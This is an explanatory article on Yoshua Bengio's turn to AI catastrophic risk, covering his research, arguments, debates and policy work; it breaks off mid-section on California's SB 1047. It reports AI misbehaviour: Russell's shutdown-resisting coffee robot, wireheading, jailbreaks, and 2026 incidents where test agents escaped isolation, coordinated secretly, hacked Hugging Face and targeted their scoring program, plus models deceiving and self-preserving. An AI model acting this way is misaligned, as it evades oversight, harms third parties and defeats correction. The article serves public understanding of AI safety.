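# Yoshua Bengio's turn to AI risk in 2023 and what came of it

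## Bengio's research and his view of AI risk before 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique of training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. All of today's chatbots are built with it. In 2023 he concluded that AI systems more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, and he began devoting most of his work to preventing one. Since then he has campaigned for regulation, chaired the International AI Safety Report (an assessment of the science for governments), proposed a design for a safer kind of system called Scientist AI, and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. Before 2023 he had spent almost four decades trying to make machines more intelligent. When interviewers asked him about machines escaping human control, he mostly said that other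 problems deserved more concern.

### From neural networks to Mila

Bengio was born in Paris in 1964 to Moroccan Jewish parents, who later moved the family to Canada, and he earned all his degrees at McGill University in Montreal. He came across neural networks around 1985, during his master's, and told Ford (2018), in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, that it was "like love at first sight". AI courses at the time taught logic and hand-written rules, and he recalled on ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that nobody else at his university cared about networks. They attracted him because a machine that learns from examples doesn't need someone to enter all its knowledge by hand. The researcher only has to find the learning procedure, which may come to a few equations.

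After his doctorate in 1991 and research posts at MIT and Bell Labs, Bengio joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. In 2000 he presented a neural language model, an ancestor of today's large language models. Older programs treated each word as a separate symbol, so they could infer little from a sequence of words that wasn't in their training data. Bengio's network represented each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and adjusted the numbers during training until words with similar uses had similar vectors. "Cat" and "dog" end up with similar vectors, so a network trained on a sentence about a cat asleep in a kitchen can make a decent guess about a dog asleep in a kitchen.

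His group's work on attention, from 2014, began as a way to improve machine translation. Earlier networks compressed a whole French text into one block of numbers and wrote the English from that. With attention, a network selects the parts of the input that matter for each word as it writes. Bengio said on ACM ByteCast that Google Translate adopted the method within two years. In 2017, researchers at Google stacked many layers of attention into the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models since.

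Bengio's laboratory grew into Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, which had about 1,000 students and researchers by 2022. In March 2019 he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep neural networks. He is the most cited computer scientist in the world, and in November 2025 he became the first AI researcher to pass a million citations on Google Scholar.

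This record explains why people listened when he changed his mind. Bengio could not be dismissed, as people who fear AI often are, for not understanding how the systems work. He also had fewer commercial ties than most of his peers. Hinton worked for Google and LeCun for Facebook, whereas Bengio, as RealClearPolicy's *AI Pioneer* (2019) noted, was one of the few leading figures to have stayed in academia full time. He was not entirely independent, since in 2016 he co-founded a company, Element AI, which sold its operations to the software firm ServiceNow in 2020. But Bengio himself would say in 2022 that skill at building neural networks is different from skill at forecasting their effects on the world.

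### Language models, agents and loss of control

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In the first stage of training, the network learns to imitate an enormous body of text by predicting each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, to reduce this penalty. The trained network can continue almost any text, including text that is false or that serves somebody's purposes, because people write such text.

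In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers and a scoring system rates them. The scores may come from human raters, a second model that predicts what the raters would prefer, or a program that checks whether mathematics or code is correct. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, whereas the earlier stage trained the model to match what people wrote.

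People call such a system general-purpose AI because one model can do many kinds of tasks. The most capable of these systems at any given time are frontier models. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a model that only answers questions leaves any action to its users. A developer can turn a language model into an agent by giving it a task, tools such as a web browser, and a loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again.

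Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend, and it requires no malice or feelings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, showed this with a toy example in a 2019 Facebook argument, preserved in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off first, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Suppose the chance of a switch-off is 1 in 100, fetching the coffee gives a reward of 1, and pressing the button doesn't reduce that reward. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so a reward-maximising robot presses it. Russell gave no figure for the chance of a switch-off, but any chance above zero gives the same result.

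Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The coffee robot example shows how misalignment could lead to this. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so an agent might resist correction even if no one had built in a survival instinct. In 2019, Bengio's friends and colleagues disagreed sharply about whether real systems would behave like the robot in the example.

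### System 2 and GFlowNets

For most of the decade before 2023, Bengio worked on what he considered the main thing missing from deep learning, the slow, deliberate thinking that works through a proof or a plan. Psychologists call this system 2, and distinguish it from system 1, the fast, intuitive thinking that recognises a face. In June 2019 he told Takahashi, in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, that the field had made a lot of progress on system 1 but that deep learning as it stood was "obviously not sufficient" for higher-level cognition. He told Ford that researchers should extend the building blocks they had developed for perception to reasoning and planning, the problems that classical AI had tried to solve. He did not want to attach a neural network to an old-fashioned logic program. This was capabilities research, meant to close the gap between machines and people. His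 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, traced the programme back to his work on attention.

Bengio's group introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, in 2021, after working on problems such as the search for new molecules. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, such as a molecule from fragments, and someone supplies a score *R*(*x*) for each finished object *x*. Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the network to keep producing the best-scoring molecule, whereas a GFlowNet learns to produce each object with probability *R*(*x*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of all the scores. If only three molecules were possible, with scores of 1, 2 and 7, they would turn up 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the time. The method works like water that enters at an empty starting point and runs through every partly built object to the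 finished ones. Training adjusts the flows until the amount entering each partial object equals the amount leaving it, and the amount arriving at each finished object equals its score. The network then picks each next step in proportion to the flow along it. This gives chemists a variety of candidates, which helps because the top one may well fail in the laboratory. The method also suits reasoning, because an explanation of some data is an object with parts too, and a network that samples explanations in proportion to their plausibility continues to produce rival explanations. From 2023 Bengio applied this property to AI safety.

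### What he said about dangerous AI, 2016 to 2022

Knight (2016) interviewed Bengio in January of that year for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* and asked about the idea that an AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio answered. He said that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. He agreed that people ought to discuss the consequences of AI, but said "I'm more worried about misuse of AI" and named military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

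A year later he attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. When Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, suggested that he had not thought about AI safety quite as much before, he replied, "True." He found Russell's technical proposals inspiring but thought the meeting had spent too little time on people misusing AI. He signed the Asilomar principles, one of which demands strict control over systems that can improve themselves. He had a reservation about the principle on alignment, which says designers should make sure that the goals of highly autonomous systems "can be assured" to match human values. He thought perfect alignment might be impossible and would have preferred wording like "we'll do our best".

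In July 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for work at Mila on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports that $1.6 million of this went to Bengio and his co-investigators, or $400,000 a year, which Bengio said was the most he could use productively. The funder hoped that his laboratory would draw talented students into safety research, though some of its technical advisers had reservations about his research plan. In a forum thread, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter said that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and that the grant showed a large change of mind. Another credited David Krueger, then one of Bengio's students, with getting him interested. Both comments are hearsay, though the first is broadly consistent with what Bengio told his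 interviewers.

Bengio gave his bluntest recorded dismissal of AI risk in 2018, when Ford asked him about the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence. Bengio said he was not concerned. He thought it was fine for some people to study the question and accepted that things might be different in a few decades, but said "that is science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He also feared that such talk drew attention away from problems that governments could act on now. When Ford pressed him for a date for human-level AI, he refused to guess, "because we have no clue", and said only that it would not happen in the next few years.

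So signing the principles and taking the grant did not mean that he expected the danger himself. The dangers he did act on in those years came from people using AI badly. He had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, and in 2018 he joined a protest to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving into that research. By his account, KAIST gave assurances that it would avoid military systems without a human in the loop. He argued that machines have no moral understanding and so should not decide who dies or who goes to prison. He did not oppose all military AI, and thought that weapons built to destroy killer robots would be a good thing. He also did not trust companies to regulate themselves, since their main aim is profit. "We have to raise flags before bad things happen," he told the journal *Nature* in an interview that Common Dreams (2019) reported.

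In 2017 and 2018 he also helped create the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a set of ethical principles that grew out of discussions with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities. From 2020 to 2022 he led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that Canada and France had promoted. Well before 2023, he was already signing letters, talking to ministers and sitting on international panels, as he did later in his career.

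In 2019 Bengio read a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines built to pursue fixed objectives will become dangerous as they become more capable. He later wrote that he had followed the argument intellectually but had not let it affect his career. Judging by a Facebook debate that autumn, it may have affected him more than this account suggests. The debate began over *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in which LeCun (2019) and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. When Russell replied with his example of a coffee-fetching robot, LeCun answered that no competent engineer would leave out the safeguards, that people could add new terms to a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved, and that a specialised guardian machine would beat a rogue one. Zador added that attacking people would be a risky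 strategy for any robot that was not all-powerful. Russell responded that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had once maximised clicks and then stopped because clicks were the wrong objective.

Bengio, who acted as moderator, wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. Bengio himself thought it reasonable to expect a solution but "not clear we can for sure" find one. He could imagine systems clever enough to foil attempts to give them harmless objectives, though probably not soon, and wrote that it "seems hard to me to completely deny that possibility". He also worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system even if others knew how to build safe ones. He liked Russell's idea that a machine should be uncertain about the consequences of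 its actions and avoid those that might hurt people, and his own technical proposals of 2023 and 2024 start from much the same idea. Still, he sided with LeCun against the "terminator scenarios" in the media, and he continued his research on system 2.

By 2022 Bengio accepted that superhuman AI was possible. After the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* ran an article that January about machines overtaking the human brain, he replied in *Superintelligence*, a post on his website, that "it will be possible to build AIs that are smarter than us". He doubted that they would be vastly smarter, because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow. He argued that governments should start regulating immediately because nobody knew how fast the technology would move. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for predicting dates, and that even an expert AI researcher's opinion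 was not enough to make such a forecast reliable.

In his 2023 essay, Bengio recalled having thought that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". In public he had been less definite, telling Takahashi in 2019 that "it could be ten years, it could be 100 years". He may have privately leaned towards the longer estimate. His choice of research suggests this, since someone who took ten years seriously would have had reason to ask sooner whether he should be helping to develop human-level AI.

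## What changed his mind in 2023, and how his views have moved since

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and soon found inputs that made it incoherent, which he took to mean that system 2 was still a long way off. But within a month or two the chatbot had begun to impress him. In his August 2023 essay, he recalled realising that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were in effect passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. He and many of his colleagues had not expected this. ChatGPT still made up facts and contradicted itself, but most of the time it could produce "the appearance of reasoning".

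GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was visibly better at system 2 tasks. Bengio thought it likely that OpenAI had kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. This was a guess, since OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built the model. He had argued in several papers that language models lacked ingredients that system 2 would need, but if scale alone could supply some of them, less was missing than he had thought. He had also spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply the rest. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, "with 90% confidence", instead of in decades or centuries.

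Bengio's concern grew gradually over that winter and spring. He signed an open letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, started reading more AI safety research, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that what he was playing with in those months would have sounded like science fiction a few years before. He had used the term "science fiction" himself in 2018 to dismiss warnings about superintelligence.

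### Why he had not seen it sooner

Bengio read Russell's argument about misaligned machines in 2019 and carried on with his work. The argument was the same in 2023. In his August essay, he explains the delay mostly in psychological terms, writing that he had been "looking the other way". People want to believe that their work does good, and a researcher with decades invested in AI has a strong motive to accept any argument that lets him continue. It was easy to argue that human-level AI was far off, that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to threaten anyone, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines that did not exist. By 2023 he also had a 20-month-old grandson, and he wrote that he could not ignore what he felt for the boy and for everyone else whose lives might be at stake.

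Bengio wrote the essay partly to correct the BBC, which had reported in a headline on 31 May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied saying this to anyone. He had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for society. He was questioning whether the direction his research was then taking fitted his values, which is a narrower doubt than regret over his life's work.

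The account is believable because it doesn't flatter him, but he wrote it after he had changed his mind, and having a motive for believing something doesn't make the belief false. Bengio accepted that converts have motives too, and said that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking. He drew from this a view about how to act when experts disagree, which he illustrated with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thought that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, as Fermi did, but that people with decisions to make should act as Szilard did.

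### Which of his reasons rested on evidence

Bengio had good reason to shorten his forecast, because in 2022 machines did something that he and most other researchers had expected to take decades. But that didn't show how much shorter the forecast should be. His figure of 5 to 20 years assumed that the remaining gap would close quickly, partly because he thought his own unfinished method was promising. He had written in 2022 that there was no scientific basis for predicting dates, and ChatGPT did not provide one. His guess about system 2 has held up fairly well, although the method is not the one he had in mind. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem before answering.

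He took his point about digital hardware from Hinton, who had made it in a talk in Cambridge that May. People pass on knowledge by speaking, at about 39 bits a second, but copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then pool the results by exchanging their internal numbers, of which there may be trillions. Engineers already train large models this way, on many machines at once. Bengio inferred that a computer with a human's ability to learn would automatically become superhuman. This is plausible, but machines did not yet have that ability, and he acknowledged that evolution had given brains some useful tricks that networks lacked. A year earlier he had also thought that many computational problems were too hard for machines to become vastly smarter than people, and fast copying does not make those problems easier.

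Demonstrations supported his worries about misuse and agents, though only with weak systems. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to "jailbreak" it by wording their requests so that it ignored its developers' restrictions. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a little data, could turn a harmless model into a malicious one at almost no cost. In the spring of 2023, a program called Auto-GPT turned ChatGPT into an agent that could act on the internet. As a joke, someone gave a version called Chaos-GPT the goal of destroying humanity, but it was far too incompetent to do any damage. These cases showed that people could easily remove safeguards and add goals. They suggested a risk of catastrophe only if the underlying models became much more capable, so his argument still depended on his estimate of how soon that would happen.

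Bengio had good grounds for claiming that nobody knew how to control an AI smarter than people, because his opponents had ideas for how it might be done but no tested method. But he needed a further argument to show that such an AI would do harm.

### The argument of May 2023

Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post of 22 May 2023, gave that argument as a chain of hypotheses and claims. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. In outline, the argument goes like this:

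1. Brains are biological machines, so it is possible to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would overtake people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far more than anyone could.
3. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train systems that pursue goals. They could therefore build an autonomous, goal-directed AI that is smarter than people.
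4. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals were aligned well enough with human needs to guarantee that it avoided harm.
5. Nobody knows how to give it goals like that, so someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as people know how to build a superintelligent one.

Few computer scientists would reject the first step. The fourth is close to true by definition, since a very capable system whose goals permit mass harm could do mass harm. But the argument relies heavily on "could", so it establishes only that a dangerous system is possible. Bengio knew this. When he raised the objection that a rogue AI might never be built, he answered "This is true" and then described how one might be.

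He thought the simplest way was for someone to do it on purpose. Once the method was public, a few genocidal people would be enough, and they would not need huge amounts of money, as the builders of a nuclear bomb do. It could also happen by accident. A system asked to fix climate change might design a virus to kill much of humanity because its instructions had not made clear what counted as harm.

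A system trained to maximise a reward might also take control of the mechanism that issues the reward, then do anything to keep it coming. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal with a wire in its brain presses a lever for pleasure until it starves. Bengio compared it to a company that lobbies to change the laws it is supposed to obey. Society wants companies to make useful goods without causing harm, but it can only tell them to make a profit within the law, and more powerful companies find more ways to follow that instruction without doing what society wants. He also expected competition among companies and armies to favour ever more autonomous systems, regardless of anyone's intentions. He suggested that a ban on autonomous agents more capable than GPT-4 would be a good start, but companies now sell such agents.

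The argument leaves out that a rogue AI would also have to defeat the people who would try to stop it and all the other AI systems they could use to do so.

### Putting numbers on it

Bengio put that step in a month later. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a post of June 2023, asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- *P*<sub>A</sub>: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.
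- *P*<sub>B</sub>: given that, someone will instruct one to do something catastrophic.
- *P*<sub>C</sub>: given that, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *P*<sub>D</sub>: if either of those things happens, existing defences will protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>).

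The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Someone who puts all four probabilities at 0.5 gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. If they trust our defences more and raise *P*<sub>D</sub> to 0.95, their estimate drops to about 2 per cent.

Bengio left readers to choose their own numbers, but in July 2023 he told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that he had arrived at a probability of around 20 per cent, using inputs much like the even odds above. His timeline also varied slightly between texts. The FAQ gave 5 to 20 years as a 95 per cent interval for superhuman AI, replacing an earlier range of 20 to 100 years. The August essay gave the same 5 to 20 years as a 90 per cent interval for human-level AI, and put his earlier estimate at "decades to centuries". These small differences suggest that the figures are a well-informed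 person's impressions rather than the result of a calculation.

### LeCun, Mitchell and the Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 Bengio took part in the Munk Debates, a public debating series in Toronto. He and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent after it. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. A three-point shift among people who had chosen to attend is weak evidence about who had the better arguments.

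Mitchell had argued for some years that stories about superintelligent machines running amok make the machines oddly stupid. By that reasoning, an AI able to design the virus in Bengio's climate example would surely know that nobody wanted it to. In the FAQ, Bengio answered this objection without naming anyone who held it. He replied that a machine may understand what we want and still not do it. Companies understand what laws are for and look for loopholes anyway. His argument is the stronger one, but it undermines his own example. His climate AI went wrong because its instructions were unclear, whereas a superintelligent system would have to understand what people meant and disregard it.

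Mitchell also worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Bengio answered that the droughts climate change is already causing don't lead anyone to ignore future sea level rise, and that both camps want regulation. He thought the alarm was helping, since it had pushed Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, then leaders of the United States and Britain, to take up AI regulation. This was thin evidence, because politicians' statements alone don't protect anyone.

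LeCun's objection was harder to answer. In 2023, as in 2019, he held that engineers would build safety into a machine's objectives, that nobody would build a system they found unsafe, and that well-behaved machines could deal with bad ones. He and Bengio, who are friends, had debated the subject many times by July 2024, when Bengio replied at length to this and about a dozen other objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

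His best answer is to the idea of building safety into an AI's objective. Suppose developers give a system a goal and a safety specification, which they write in ordinary language because nobody can formally define everything that is unacceptable. If the system can achieve the goal without coming near the limits of the specification, there is no problem. If it can't, it will tend to look for a reading of the specification that still allows the goal, as a company's lawyers look for a reading of the law that still allows the profit. A more capable system will find more of these readings. People amend laws when companies find loopholes, but Bengio doubted that we would get many chances to correct our instructions to a superintelligence.

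LeCun could reply that we will get plenty of chances before then, with weaker systems, which is how engineers made aircraft safe. That reply depends largely on AI improving gradually. In the FAQ, Bengio granted that gradual improvement would give society a chance to adapt. He was most concerned that someone might find a better algorithm, run it at the scale companies already use, and suddenly get a system far more intelligent than anything people have handled before. He gave reasons to think this was possible, but no reason to think it was likely.

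Bengio replied that whether good AIs would beat bad ones depends on whether attack is easier than defence. He gave the example of a biological weapon, which an attacker can prepare in secret and release all at once while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Armies rarely use such weapons because the disease might spread back to their own side, a risk an AI would not face. The example shows that having more good AIs than bad ones may not be enough, but not that the defence would fail. An attacker would still need laboratories, materials and human help, and Bengio mostly answered that an AI could pay or manipulate people. *P*<sub>D</sub> therefore remained the least supported number in his formula, though LeCun had no evidence for a high value either.

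Bengio and his critics disagree about the burden of proof. Bengio thought that, with so much at stake, we should have very strong evidence before concluding that there was nothing to worry about. Some critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else. Bengio answered that the chance isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put 5 per cent on AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. If that estimate is at all reliable, the comparison fails. But Bengio himself had said in 2022 that building neural networks does not make someone good at forecasting their effects. He trusted the figure only "to some extent" and agreed that it could not drive policy alone.

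### His estimates since 2023

When Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in 2025, his range was 5 to 10 years, or 2030 to 2035. In 2023 it had been 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. The latest date had therefore come forward by eight years, while the earliest had moved back by two. The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same milestone, and neither is precise enough to support strong conclusions from the difference.

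Bengio has rarely given probabilities of catastrophe. In the 2024 essay he cited the survey's 5 per cent and gave no figure of his own. Headlines have sometimes made him sound more definite. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning about machines with their own "preservation goals" and put the danger within ten years. That article appeared in May 2026, but *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, in The Next Web, pointed out that the interview behind it dated from October 2025, so it doesn't show that he became gloomier in 2026. In January 2026 he had said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of his work on Scientist AI. He was more hopeful that a safe design existed, though not necessarily that companies would use it.

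The evidence available to him changed more than his numerical estimates did. In 2023 he was reasoning about what future systems might do. By June 2025, when he launched LawZero, he could list things that existing models had already done, including deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation (Fortune, 2025). At the launch of the second International AI Safety Report in 2026, he told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

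### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI said it did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

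In his essay *AI Is at a Turning Point* (9 September 2026), Bengio called that year's cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traced the behaviour to the two stages of training. People wrote the training text in pursuit of their own goals, so a model that imitates it picks up patterns of goal-seeking along with the language. After reinforcement learning, the system goes on acting as if the rewards were still coming. Some of those rewards are vague, and a model rewarded for pleasing human raters may learn to flatter or mislead them.

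The rest of the explanation applies the coffee-robot argument of 2019 to real systems. Learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any goal, just as staying switched on does. Agents whose goals overlap can also do better by communicating, which would explain the message board. Bengio added that by "seeking" or "trying" he meant a mechanism and was not claiming that the systems were conscious. He presented the whole account as hypotheses.

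The incidents support part of what he argued in 2023. No one told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They broke the rules to do better at their assigned task, as one would expect from his point about goals and loopholes. Targeting the scoring program is also close to wireheading. The incidents also count against LeCun's claim that competent engineers would put in the safeguards. OpenAI's engineers are competent, and the company had strong reasons to avoid breaking into another firm, but its safeguards failed.

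However, the incidents do not refute LeCun's broader view that people will find faults in weaker systems and fix them. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they had done. The incidents resembled loss of control, but people could have stopped the system and for a week did not know that they needed to. They did not involve a malicious person with a powerful AI, the route Bengio had thought simplest in 2023, and they revealed little about how we would fare against a system much smarter than we are.

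In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, compared the hack with an AI takeover. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (80,000 Hours, 2026), he thought it had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents had not treated people as obstacles or aimed to take over completely. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can, so his account of what was missing deserves some weight. The same two elements separate a break-in from the catastrophe that Bengio described in 2023.

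"People like me have been expecting this for a long time," Bengio told AFP on 15 September, in an interview The Straits Times published as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. His claim is fair for the cheating and the unplanned goals. In the same interview, he called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and said that an attack that shut down a banking system would be serious enough. He had not softened the warning by 24 November, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

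Bengio suspects that imitation and reinforcement learning both produce something like self-preservation, but the incidents don't show how much each contributed. If the behaviour comes mostly from reinforcement learning, developers might keep today's pretrained models and change only the later training, but if imitation contributes much, they would have to change how models learn from human text. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve unless developers rethink how they train them.

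## Letters, testimony and legislation

Bengio does not count on AI companies to change their methods voluntarily, and since March 2023 he has been asking governments to make them. His efforts have led to little binding law. The main exception is in the European Union, where he helped write the guidance for a law that legislators had already passed. California adopted a weaker law a year after its governor vetoed the bill Bengio had backed. His other appeals may have changed what politicians talk about, which is harder to measure.

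### Two open letters in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in late March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It proposed that developers use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would check. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute ran the campaign, and Bengio's part was to sign the letter. His name came first on a list that grew to more than 30,000. In *Slowing Down Development of AI Systems Passing the Turing Test*, a post of 5 April, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

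The laboratories did not pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, was setting up his own AI company. By December, Google had announced a Gemini model that it said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

On 17 April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered the letter with an open letter of their own. They found parts of the appeal alarmist but shared its main concern, and they promised rules for powerful general-purpose models. The Act, adopted in 2024, contains such rules. But EU governments had already proposed in December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, that the Act cover general-purpose AI, so the appeal probably strengthened an existing plan.

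On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's and Bengio's names came first. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. This was easier for them than signing the March letter because the statement didn't commit them to a policy.

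Rishi Sunak said that the British government was looking at the statement very carefully, and a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament that September. Most open letters produce weaker signs of influence. However, Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the three company heads on 24 May, so he may well have called the summit anyway. The summit led governments to commission the scientific assessment that Bengio chairs.

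### The US Senate and the paper in *Science*

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He told the senators that governments can affect all four things that determine how dangerous an AI system is: who has access to it, how well its goals match human ones, how intelligent it is, and how much it can do in the world. He asked for national and international regulation that puts public safety first and for much more safety research. Because no regulation would be perfect, he also wanted research on defences against rogue AI, conducted in secure laboratories supervised by several countries.

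That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a framework for a law under which an independent body would license advanced AI. Bengio favoured licensing, but Altman had already recommended it to the same subcommittee in May. Congress did not pass a law based on the framework.

The United States came closest to a binding rule with an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications), and to share the results of their safety tests. A company with 30,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, would need about 96 days to reach that threshold, so the order was aimed at a handful of very large developers. Nothing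 in the public record connects the threshold to Bengio's testimony. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Bengio made more specific demands in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which he and 24 co-authors published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI were about safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They also wanted developers to have to show that their systems were safe, instead of regulators having to show that they were dangerous. Developers would do this with a safety case, a structured argument with stated assumptions and evidence, as is usual in aviation.

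Because the pace of progress was uncertain, Bengio and his co-authors proposed rules that take effect automatically. A government would decide in advance which abilities in a model should trigger stricter requirements. If AI advanced quickly, the requirements would apply at once, and if progress slowed, companies would avoid most of the cost. This is a good way to get people with different forecasts to agree, since a sceptic who expects no dangerous abilities should also expect the requirements not to be triggered. The approach depends on tests that reliably detect those abilities, and the co-authors listed better testing among the unsolved research problems.

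The day after the paper appeared, governments met at a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to say in advance what level of risk would make them stop developing a model. These promises resembled the paper's proposal but were voluntary. An early version of the paper, public since October 2023, may have contributed to them, although Anthropic had published a similar policy the month before. No country has written the one-third share into law.

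### Bills in California and Canada

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, submit to yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

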